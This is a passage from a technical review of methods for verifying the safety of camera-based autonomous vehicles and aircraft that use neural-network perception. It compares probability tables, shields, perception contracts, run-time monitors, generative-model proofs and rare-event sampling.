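The worked example in the paper instead divides the entries of each separate matrix by that matrix's row totals, which gives the accuracy within each group. When the way is clear, the network is right 95% of the time if the check passes and 50% of the time if it fails. A guard would have to discard the 41% of inputs that fail the check, including most of the correct collision warnings.

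A controller for this robot consists of four probabilities of waiting, one for each column of the table. Calinescu and colleagues tried every combination in steps of 0.1, which makes 14,641 controllers, and used PRISM to compute the safety and journey time of each. Here are four of them, calculated from the table and the model's travel times, assuming that a collision can happen only if the other machine is nearby:

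| When the robot waits | Probability of no collision | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.800 | 10.5 s |
| After every "collision" | 0.972 | 12.3 s |
| After every "collision" and 80% of "clear" answers | 0.987 | 21.8 s |
| Always, unless the answer is "clear" and passes the check | 0.988 | 14.0 s |

A controller is *Pareto-optimal* if no other candidate is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. The third controller is not Pareto-optimal, because the fourth is slightly safer and nearly eight seconds faster. The third ignores the check, so it has to wait after most "clear" answers to avoid acting on the few that are wrong. The second and fourth controllers offer different trade-offs between speed and safety, and the method leaves the choice between them to the designer.

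In the full study, controllers that used both checks came closest to what perfect perception would allow, and those that used neither did worst. Adding a second check helped much less than adding the first. The search took under an hour on a laptop.

The other study concerns a car that drives itself but may ask the driver to take over. A network classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive from eye movements, heart rate and other data. The controller chooses among eight combinations of visual, acoustic and vibrating alerts. Over a 45-minute trip, the expected risk score must not exceed 100, and the expected nuisance score must not exceed 6,000. There were too many possible controllers to test them all, so the researchers used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the best candidates. The search ran for five hours on five processors.

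In the 2022 results, the average distance from the best trade-offs under perfect perception, on a scale that combines risk and nuisance, was 300 without checks, 78 with the robustness check, 48 with the confidence check and 41 with both. Running both checks took 110 milliseconds per prediction, while the United Nations regulation that inspired the system allows 30 seconds to notice that a driver is unavailable. The training and test data came from people in a driving simulator, but the risk and nuisance figures are the model's predictions.

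Calinescu and colleagues also ran the search on models in which the network was always right. The predicted outcomes typically differed from the actual ones, and in the driver study none of the predictions met both requirements.

Two proven results are useful in design. First, if no controller could meet the requirements with perfect perception, none can with the real network, so a designer can rule out an infeasible project before collecting any images. Second, adding an extra check never makes the best available controller worse, because a controller can always ignore the check.

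That second proof assumes exact tables. In practice, each extra check splits the same test data into smaller groups. A search through thousands of controllers also tends to favour those that benefit from chance errors in the tables, so the chosen controller's predicted safety is likely to be too high. A developer can correct for this by recomputing the figure with fresh test data. DeepDECS doesn't calculate confidence intervals, which Păsăreanu and colleagues added in their later work.

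### Blocking commands that might be unsafe

An engineer may not want to replace the controller at all. Scarbro and colleagues instead place a filter, called a *shield*, between the controller and the vehicle. They build it in three steps:

1. For each true state $s$ and command $a$, PRISM computes $\sigma(s,a)$, the probability of reaching a forbidden state within a set number of steps after command $a$, assuming perfect perception and the safest possible commands from then on. The shield permits $a$ in state $s$ if $\sigma(s,a) \le \lambda$, where the engineer chooses $\lambda$.
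2. The perception network returns a set of possible states instead of a single estimate.
3. The vehicle may carry out a command only if the shield permits it in every state in the set.

The sets come from *conformal prediction*. The developer runs the network on calibration images kept out of training and records the probability it gives to the true class of each image. The developer then chooses a cut-off that the true class reaches in the required share of these images. In operation, the set contains every class whose probability reaches the cut-off. Scarbro and colleagues set aside 825 of their 5,500 images (15%) for calibration. Under the standard formula, the true class must reach the cut-off in 785 of these images for 95% coverage, and in 822 for 99.5%. As long as new images come from the same source as the calibration images, the set contains the true class with at least the chosen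 probability.

If the set contains "far left, straight" and "far right, straight", a turn in either direction could take the aircraft off the taxiway, so "straight on" is the only safe command. If the set contains "far left, nose left" and "far right, nose right", one state requires a right turn and the other a left turn. No command is safe for both, and the aircraft is *stuck*. The paper does not specify what should happen next, but suggests stopping, taking another picture or alerting an operator.

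The researchers tested the conformal shield on their simulated taxiing robot for up to 30 moves, with coverages of 95%, 99% and 99.5%. They compared it with a shield that uses only the network's single best estimate. The conformal shield generally lowered the probability of failure, and higher coverage lowered it further. But higher coverage produced larger sets, so the robot got stuck more often. At 95% coverage, the robot seldom got stuck and was more likely to complete its run than with the single-estimate shield. At 99% and 99.5%, it was less likely to complete its run than with that shield, and failures fell partly because some runs ended early.

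The paper gives the shield's lookahead as five steps, but a single move takes five program steps in the published model, so the shield probably looked only one move ahead. This would explain why it permitted at least one command in every state under perfect perception, even with $\lambda = 0.1$. Commands go wrong 10% of the time in this model, so a robot at the far left and pointing left fails on its next move with probability at least 0.1. Over two moves, the probability of failure is at least 0.145, so the shield would have had to forbid every command in that state.

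An error probability describes a whole run, but a coverage guarantee applies to only one picture. With 95% coverage and independent errors, the probability that all 30 sets in a run contain the true state is $0.95^{30} \approx 0.21$. If the errors may depend on each other, the chance of at least one miss can be bounded by adding up the 30 individual chances, but this gives 1.5, which guarantees nothing. With 99.5% coverage the bound is 0.15, so all 30 sets contain the true state with probability at least 0.85. A miss doesn't necessarily cause an accident, since the command may still be safe in the true state.

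Coverage is also an average over states. If all 15 states were equally common, and the network covered one of them only 60% of the time and each of the others 97.5% of the time, the average would still be 95%. A vehicle that spent much of its time in the state with 60% coverage would get far less protection.

The shield changes how often the robot visits each state. Scarbro and colleagues collected their images by placing the robot at random, while a shielded robot visits the states its permitted commands lead to. They propose running the shielded system to collect new calibration images, rebuilding the shield and repeating the process. They leave this procedure and a proof of safety over a whole run to future work.

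The researchers prove a bound for perfect perception. If the vehicle starts in a state where the shield permits some command and never gets stuck, its probability of failing within $n$ moves is at most $1-(1-\lambda)^n$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and 30 moves, this is 0.96, so the bound is weak even with perfect perception. To evaluate the shield with the real network, the researchers again used a perception table, counting how often each set appeared for each true state. PRISM then computed the probabilities of failing, getting stuck and finishing. The results for whole runs therefore depend on the usual assumptions that error rates are fixed and independent.

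### Training against the dangerous errors

The network itself can also change. Ordinary training reduces the average error, although errors of similar size can have very different consequences. Take the unguarded TaxiNet aircraft when it is right of the line with its nose to the right:

| Estimate | Command | Probability of failure within two moves |
|---|---|---|
| Right, nose right (correct) | Turn left | 0 |
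| Right, straight | Turn left | 0 |
| Centre, straight | Straight on | 0.20 |
| Centre, nose left | Turn right | 1 |

*Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022) uses differences in the risk of perception errors to train the network. The risk $\rho(s,\epsilon)$ is the future cost of making the error $\epsilon$ in state $s$ with a given controller. The final network doesn't exist yet, so the calculation assumes a probability distribution for later errors. In case this assumption is wrong, the engineer can average the cost over only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%.

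The risk enters training in two places. One is the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. If $L$ is the ordinary loss and $\hat s$ the estimate, the new loss is

$$L(s,\hat s) + c\,\rho(s,\hat s - s),$$

where $c$ sets the weight of safety relative to accuracy. The other is the choice of training images. Corso and colleagues take more images from states where the difference

$$w(s) = \max_{\epsilon}\rho(s,\epsilon) - \rho(s,0)$$

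is large, meaning that an error there would make matters much worse. A state in which a crash is certain has a high risk but a low $w$, because even a perfect estimate wouldn't help.

They first tested both ideas on a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright, with a network estimating its angle and speed from noisy images. The pendulum stayed up for an average of 234 of a possible 500 steps when the network was trained with the ordinary loss, and 492 with the new loss. In a separate test with only 50 training images, it stayed up for an average of 152 steps when the images came evenly from all states, and for all 500 steps in every trial when the researchers chose the images by $w$.

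The larger test used a detector that finds other aircraft in camera images so that a collision-avoidance system can climb or descend. The researchers simulated 1,000 encounters that would all end in a near mid-air collision (within 50 m vertically and 100 m horizontally) without avoidance. Choosing training images by risk reduced these near-collisions by 33% compared with ordinary training. Adding the new loss brought the reduction to 37%, so most of the benefit came from the choice of images. The most valuable images showed situations with just enough time to avoid a collision.

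Corso and colleagues counted only missed aircraft as risky, because false alarms in their model reduce efficiency but don't cause collisions. The 37% figure therefore doesn't include the efficiency lost to unnecessary manoeuvres. The method also assumes that each estimate depends only on the present state, which excludes systems that track objects over time. Corso and colleagues describe the method as a design aid and say that the resulting network still needs separate safety testing.

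A network trained for one controller may also need retraining when the steering logic changes, because a new controller changes which errors are dangerous. An engineer can reuse the perception table after such a change. Katz, Corso and two colleagues later worked on the reverse problem, deriving requirements for a perception system from a safety target, in a paper that *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* cites. Badithela took the same approach to calculate the recall a car needs.

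### What an assessor can use

For the guarded TaxiNet aircraft, the analysis supports the claim that an aircraft starting on the line and pointing straight stays within both limits for ten moves with probability 0.91. An assessor can trace this probability back to image counts, a page of steering rules and a model of the aircraft's motion, and can change any of them to see how much the result depends on it. A test accuracy of 76% does not, by itself, show how likely the aircraft is to stay within its limits. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that such analyses could fill one of the gaps in quantitative evaluation for future AI certification.

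The claim also needs evidence from outside the model. The developer would have to show where and when the camera took the test images, and compare the modelled turns with measured ones. Recordings of consecutive frames could show whether errors repeat. The most direct evidence would be closed-loop runs in which about 91% of aircraft stay within the limits. Păsăreanu and colleagues planned to validate their models through hardware simulations but had not yet done so.

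Very small probabilities deserve particular suspicion. Confirming a limit of one in a million by direct testing would take about three million independent runs without a failure. A model can produce much smaller numbers from much less data, but only by multiplying probabilities. The 3-in-100-million chance of aborting was calculated this way from 11,108 pictures, so an assessor who doubts that the ten readings are independent has no reason to accept it.

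European aviation rules on machine learning are still being developed. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI to match the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. A notice by the Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), dates the proposal to 10 November 2025. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics, according to Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*. The public consultation was to last three months. EASA also planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

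EASA states in its terms for the project that the work builds on its guidance for "Level 1&2 machine learning applications". These levels cover AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them. An aircraft that taxis without a pilot's supervision would go beyond both. None of the TaxiNet models includes a pilot, but a model of a system that advises or assists one would have to, because the pilot may notice a wrong estimate or come to rely on the estimates too much.

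The AI Act requires data to be examined for biases that could affect health and safety, especially where outputs influence later inputs, as they do in a closed loop. EASA slides list this requirement among the points that the agency has compared with its own objectives. TaxiNet's tendency to report "nose left" is such a bias. The confusion matrix shows it, and the Markov chain provides an estimate of its effect on the aircraft's path.

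## How do other ways of verifying vision-based systems compare?

The probability of an accident calculated from a perception table is correct only if errors occur independently at the measured rates. Other methods rely on different assumptions about the camera and the network, and most are meant to prove that no accident can happen. The table below compares each method's assumptions, the guarantee that follows from them, and what remains of that guarantee if they are false.

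| Approach | Assumption | Guarantee | If the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception table | Error rates are fixed and errors independent | A probability of an accident | The probability may be too high or too low |
| Limit on errors | No error exceeds a stated limit | No accident | No guarantee and no estimate of the risk |
| Monitor on the network's outputs | The model of the vehicle's motion is exact | No accident, but the vehicle may have to stop | Accidents become possible |
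| Model of the images | The model can produce every image the camera will deliver | No accident from the verified starting states | Nothing is known about the missing images |
| Known geometry | The camera and the object's shape are known and pixel noise is limited | A limit on the position error | The error may exceed the limit |
| Rare-event sampling | Error rates depend only on the listed variables | An estimated probability of an accident | The estimate may be wrong by many orders of magnitude |

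(The list is not complete. Mitra and colleagues published a survey of formal verification for vision-based systems in 2024.)

### Limits on the size of an error

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois uses *perception contracts*, which state the estimates a network may return in each true state. Miao and colleagues give the definition. Let $R$ be a region of safe states that the vehicle should never leave, $M(x)$ the set of estimates allowed in state $x$, and $h(x,e)$ the network's estimate under environmental conditions $e$. With the controller $g$ and dynamics $f$ as before, the contract requires

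$$h(x,e) \in M(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(x, g(M(x))) \subseteq R$$

for every $x$ in $R$ and every condition on the developer's list. The first requirement, *conformance*, means that the network keeps to the contract. The second, *correctness*, means that any allowed estimate leads to a command that keeps the vehicle in $R$. If both hold, the vehicle stays in $R$ for ever.

In an invented example, an aircraft is $x$ metres to the right of the line and its controller removes half the estimated offset $y$ at each step, so the next offset is $x - y/2$. To keep the aircraft within 8 m of the line, the contract can allow any estimate from $2x-16$ to $2x+16$. This range is −16 to 16 m when the aircraft is on the line and 0 to 32 m when it is 8 m to the right. In the second case, the estimated distance can be badly wrong, but the estimate must not place the aircraft left of the line. TaxiNet's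 estimates never exceed 8 m, so this contract would restrict them only when the aircraft was more than 4 m off the line.

A perception table with classes 3.2 m wide would lose most of this detail. But the contract doesn't specify how often the network breaks it. Software can prove correctness because it concerns only the controller and the dynamics, but developers can only test conformance on data. Păsăreanu and colleagues make the same point about the safe approximate abstractions that Hsieh, Mitra and colleagues published in 2022, which rely on data to measure how close the real network comes to the approximation. Miao and colleagues suspect that conformance failed in the cruise-control scenarios that their correction could not make safe.

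Testing a contract gives a crude upper limit on the risk. If 10,000 independent test images contain no breach, the breach rate is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. Over 29 steps, the chance of any breach is then at most 29 × 0.0003, or about 0.9%. This limit holds however the errors depend on one another, whereas the Markov chain restricts that dependence. But the breach rate must still be below 0.03% in the states and conditions the vehicle meets.

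Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, computed the worst case for a taxiing aircraft with continuous steering. The aircraft moves at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the centre line for 20 seconds. In time steps, the calculation would look like this:

$$V_k(x) = \min\Big\{\,10-|p|,\;\; \min_{|e|\le \bar e}\, V_{k-1}\big(\text{next}(x,\,x+e)\big)\Big\}, \qquad V_0(x) = 10-|p|.$$

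Here $p$ is the aircraft's offset in state $x$, $\bar e$ is the limit on the errors, and $\text{next}(x, x+e)$ is the next state when the controller acts on the wrong estimate $x+e$. $V_k(x)$ is the smallest distance to the runway's edge that errors within this limit can cause within $k$ steps, so a starting state $x$ is safe if $V_k(x)$ is positive. Lin and colleagues solve the continuous-time version on a grid of about a million points in at most two seconds. For this controller, the worst error is always at one end of the allowed range, so they could calculate the worst case without approximating the controller.

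The researchers took the limits from the network's errors on simulated test images. An aircraft that starts on the line stays on the runway if the limits cover up to 99.68% of those errors, but at 99.7% coverage the worst errors can push it off. They then varied how strongly the controller reacts to offset and heading, and found controllers that remain safe at 99.7%.

The 99.68% figure is the share of single images whose errors stay within the limits, not the probability of a safe run. If the network processed one image a second and its errors were independent, at least one error would exceed the limits in 6% of 20-second runs, rising to 72% at 20 images a second. Most of these runs would probably still be safe, because a large error that lasts a twentieth of a second hardly moves an aircraft. The worst-case analysis, by contrast, allows errors to stay at their most harmful values for the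 full 20 seconds. The method provides no way to calculate an accident rate from these facts.

Worst-case pessimism is useful when errors persist. In a second study, of a rover avoiding obstacles, Lin and colleagues also ran 10,000 simulations with random errors from each starting point. The simulations missed many of the unsafe starting points that the worst-case calculation found. Random errors tend to cancel out, but a shadow can push every estimate the same way for minutes.

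### Working out what the network must get right

*Assumption Generation*, by Păsăreanu and colleagues, starts without any limit on the errors. The researchers leave the network out, allow any estimate at any moment, and calculate which sequences of estimates keep the aircraft safe. They call the result the *weakest assumption*, because it rules out no sequence unnecessarily. Their TaxiNet model has three classes of position (left, centre and right) and three of heading. The algorithm works as follows:

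1. Combine the controller and the dynamics, with an error state for leaving the taxiway or turning too far.
2. Hide the commands, so that only the estimates (and, if wanted, the true states) remain visible.
3. Work backwards from the error state, and mark every state from which the system can reach it before the next estimate. No network could prevent these errors.
4. Merge all the states that the same sequence of estimates could lead to. If any of them is an error, treat the merged state as one.
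5. Remove the error state and all transitions into it. Sequences that can never occur stay permitted.

With only the estimates visible, the result has seven states, and a run-time monitor can follow it by reading TaxiNet's outputs. Each of the seven corresponds to one true state of the aircraft:

| Where the aircraft is | Commands the monitor permits |
|---|---|
| Centre, straight | Any |
| Centre, nose left | Turn right, straight on |
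| Centre, nose right | Turn left, straight on |
| Left, straight | Turn right, straight on |
| Right, straight | Turn left, straight on |
| Left, nose left | Turn right |
| Right, nose right | Turn left |

The monitor can track the true position even if every estimate is wrong, because each command in this model has exactly one effect. The starting state and the list of commands are therefore enough to work out where the aircraft is. The sizes of the larger monitors fit this explanation. With 101 position classes, the aircraft can reach 301 of the 303 combinations of position and heading, and the monitor has 301 states. The calculation took 82 seconds.

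The guarantee assumes nothing about the camera but relies completely on the model of the aircraft's motion. For example, a command to go straight might sometimes turn the aircraft right. Afterwards, the aircraft could be in the centre pointing straight or on the right pointing right, and only a left turn is safe in both cases. That turn could leave it on the left pointing left, where it has to turn right, or on the right pointing straight, where a right turn would take it off the taxiway. No command is safe in both cases, so the monitor would have to stop the aircraft after two moves, however good the network was. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that an assumption that uses only estimates can be too strict to allow any behaviour, and that other sensors might supply the true state.

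With exact motion, the monitor stops the aircraft only when the next command would break a limit, so the probability of a stop equals the probability of failure without the monitor. Applying the paper's error rates one move at a time gives a stop probability of 0.08 within two moves, 0.27 within five and 0.49 within ten. The five-class model gave a lower failure probability for ten moves, 0.175. With three classes, one wrong turn puts the aircraft next to the edge. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed the probability of a stop for two versions of the network. It approached 1 for both as the runs got longer, but more slowly for the more accurate version.

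If the true states stay visible as well, the same algorithm yields requirements for single images. For example, when the aircraft is on the right with its nose to the right, TaxiNet may report "right, nose right", "right, straight" or "centre, nose right", because all three lead to a left turn. By the published rates, it identifies both classes correctly 31% of the time in that state, but gives one of the three acceptable answers 74% of the time. A developer can test these requirements on ordinary labelled images, and a network that met all of them would keep the modelled aircraft safe. The project's industrial partner was using them to help write requirements for the network.

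### Proofs about generated images

Contracts and monitors don't examine the network itself. Proving something about its calculations requires a description of the images it may receive. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz et al., 2022) used a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), which learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The GAN takes the aircraft's offset, its heading and two further numbers that account for other variation, and produces an 8-by-16-pixel image. Connecting its output to the perception network and controller makes a single network with four inputs instead of 128, which is few enough for existing verification tools.

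These verifiers slightly overestimate the range of possible steering angles at every step. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) explains that steering more than once a second therefore shrinks the region they can prove safe, although it would normally improve the steering. The paper avoids this problem by approximating the network with a set of linear controllers, each with enough added uncertainty to cover its difference from the network.

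Akinwande and colleagues report the most complete results so far, for a car that must stop before an obstacle. They divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. A cell counts as verified if the car is safe from every start in it, for any image the image model can produce, and as unsafe if at least one start leads to a failure.

| Image model | Method | Verified | Unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
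|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, greyscale | Earlier method (Cai, Fan and Bak) | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Their method first looks for failures by random sampling, then bounds where the car can go from each remaining cell. Where those bounds are too loose, it works backwards from the collision to show that the car can't reach it from that cell. This backward analysis accounted for 3,774 of the 6,536 cells verified in the greyscale test. In the colour test, nearly all of the undecided cells were ones the researchers had not yet analysed.

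The *world model* in the last row is Akinwande and colleagues' own image generator, which takes physical conditions such as lighting as inputs. On a standard similarity score where 1 means identical, its colour images score 0.823 against held-out simulator frames. The greyscale GAN scores 0.449 and loses much of the structure of the scene. The only complete result uses the GAN, the less realistic of the two image models. It is a proof about the perception network and controller, but only for images that this GAN can produce, and the paper gives no formal guarantee connecting either image model to a camera.

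The computing time also depends on the network. In ten GPU-hours, the method verified 120 cells with a small convolutional network but only 10 with a larger one based on attention, the mechanism behind most recent large models. A developer would prefer the larger network because its distance estimates were more than twice as accurate.

### Objects of known shape

Runway markings and traffic signs have standard shapes, and the laws of optics determine how they appear from any position, so an image model based on this geometry doesn't have to learn from data. In *Perception with Guarantees*, Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026) use such a model to calculate the camera's position and angle without a trained perception network. They divide all possible positions and angles into boxes in advance, and calculate where the marking could appear in the image from anywhere in each box. When an image arrives,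 they discard the boxes that don't fit it and use the corners of the marking to narrow down the rest.

The true position and angle were inside the calculated set for all 100 simulated images of a landing and for all 138 real images of a slow-vehicle sign. For the real images, the set took up 5.5% of the search space on average, or 1.2% after the researchers removed some of the noise. Processing each image took about two to three seconds on a laptop processor. An aircraft landing at 70 m/s would travel 150 to 200 m in that time. The researchers expect a faster implementation to help.

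The guarantee holds if the noise affects at most a set number of pixels and never erases the object's edges. Ladner and colleagues set this limit at 1% of the image after measuring the noise, so the 138 successes are weak evidence that the noise in new images would stay within it. Fog or a worn marking could erase an edge, and the method might then discard the true position.

Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, keep the neural network and prove a limit on its error. They generate an image for every position and angle on a fine grid and record the network's largest error, $\epsilon$. Any other position is at most one grid step $\eta$ from a tested one. If images change by at most $L_1$ per unit of movement, and the network's output by at most $L_2$ per unit of change in the image, then the error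 anywhere is at most

$$\epsilon + \eta + L_1 L_2\,\eta.$$

The first term is the error at the nearest grid point, the second is the distance to that point, and the third is the most that the network's estimate can change over that distance. For the slow-vehicle sign, this gives 375.4 + 50 + 8.3, or about 434 mm. The corresponding limit for the angle is 21.8 degrees.

For runway markings scaled down to 30 by 10 cm and seen from 1.2 to 4 m away, the limits on the network's error are 2,033 mm and 31.5 degrees. These limits are too wide to steer by, but they reflect the network's actual errors rather than a loose calculation. At one of the millions of grid positions, the network is wrong by 1,963 mm, although its median error in a separate test was only 128 mm. A random test set could easily have missed that position.

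The weak point in the formula is $L_1$, which the paper sets to 1. A black-and-white pixel changes all at once, however small the movement, so no finite value can be right for arbitrarily small movements. An assessor would want evidence that 1 is right for movements of up to a grid step. The effect may be modest, since a value of 10 would raise the sign's limit only from 434 to 508 mm. The marking must also be completely visible, and the noise must stay within a set limit. Where these conditions hold, a developer could use the result as the error limit in a worst-case calculation like that of Lin and colleagues, who had to estimate theirs from test data.

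### Simulating failures that almost never happen

Simulation places the fewest restrictions on the model. The controller can have a memory, the vehicle can move continuously, and nobody has to define classes. But a good system rarely fails, so its failures are hard to find by simulation. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) considers a detector that misses 1% of images and a car that crashes after 20 misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of a crash is $10^{-40}$, which is too small for ordinary simulation to find one in practice.

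*Importance sampling* makes failures common in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards. If the simulated detector misses 90% of images instead of 1%, then 12% of runs contain 20 misses in a row. Each of these runs counts with a weight of $(0.01/0.9)^{20}$, and the average comes back to $10^{-40}$. In general, the estimate from $N$ runs is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} [\,\text{run } i \text{ fails}\,]\;\frac{p(\text{run } i)}{q(\text{run } i)},$$

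where $p$ is the probability of the run with the real detector's error rates and $q$ its probability with the exaggerated ones.

Innes and Ramamoorthy applied this to a simulated car that must brake when the car in front stops. They trained a small neural network to predict the probability of detection from 14 numbers that describe each object's type, position and rotation, and how much of it is hidden. The training data were a real detector's results for 37,498 objects in recorded traffic. The network serves the same purpose as a perception table, but takes continuous inputs instead of classes. The sampling program adjusted its exaggerated error rates over ten rounds of 100 runs before making the final estimate.

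| Sampling method | Failures in final runs | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| Real error rates | 0 of 10,000 | 0 |
| Every detection missed half the time | 77 of 100 | $2.6\times10^{-48}$ |
| Adjusted error rates | 52 of 100 | $5.0\times10^{-15}$ |

The two nonzero estimates differ by 33 orders of magnitude, although both methods produced many crashes. Missing half of all detections causes crashes with many more misses than necessary, so they would almost never happen with the real detector. The resulting estimate leaves out the much likelier crashes in which the detector fails only at the critical moments. Even the better estimate has a standard error of $3.8\times10^{-15}$.

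That standard error covers only the sampling. The calculation also assumes, as the Markov chain does, that misses are independent. One car in a million that the detector never recognises would raise the crash probability to about $10^{-6}$, 200 million times the estimate. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that their 14 numbers leave out weather and time of day, and that the error model can't produce false alarms.

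A simulation also needs a probability for everything that varies, even when nobody knows that probability, as with how hard the car in front will brake. With a Markov decision process, the analyst can leave the braking unspecified and find the worst case, while a simulation only covers the braking that the analyst programmed.

### When to use a probability table

A table is most useful for a network that makes dangerous errors regularly. The run-time guard for TaxiNet still accepts 76 test images in which the nose points right but the network reports left. A worst-case analysis that allows those errors would find the aircraft unsafe with or without the guard. The table shows that the guard roughly halves the risk, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to install it.

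A table also suits a network that the developer bought from a supplier and can run but not inspect. The proofs about generated images need the network's internal weights and take more computation as the network grows, whereas a larger network doesn't make a table any slower to analyse. The thousand GPU-hours did produce a proof covering every image the GAN can generate, though, while a table summarises only the images somebody collected.

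Limits on the error are better suited to a controller that reacts to the exact offset, because they retain the size of each error and don't force the vehicle's motion into classes. They also work better against deliberate interference. Someone who paints a false line on a taxiway chooses what the camera sees, so error rates from ordinary images no longer apply. A contract still protects the aircraft as long as the resulting errors stay within it, and the monitor protects it whatever the network outputs, provided that the model of the aircraft's motion is right.

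Developers can combine these methods. Păsăreanu and colleagues proved that their monitor keeps the modelled aircraft safe, and used a perception table to find out how often the monitor would stop the aircraft. Lin and colleagues plan to add probabilities to their worst-case calculation, which might eventually show how much risk remains when an error exceeds the limit.
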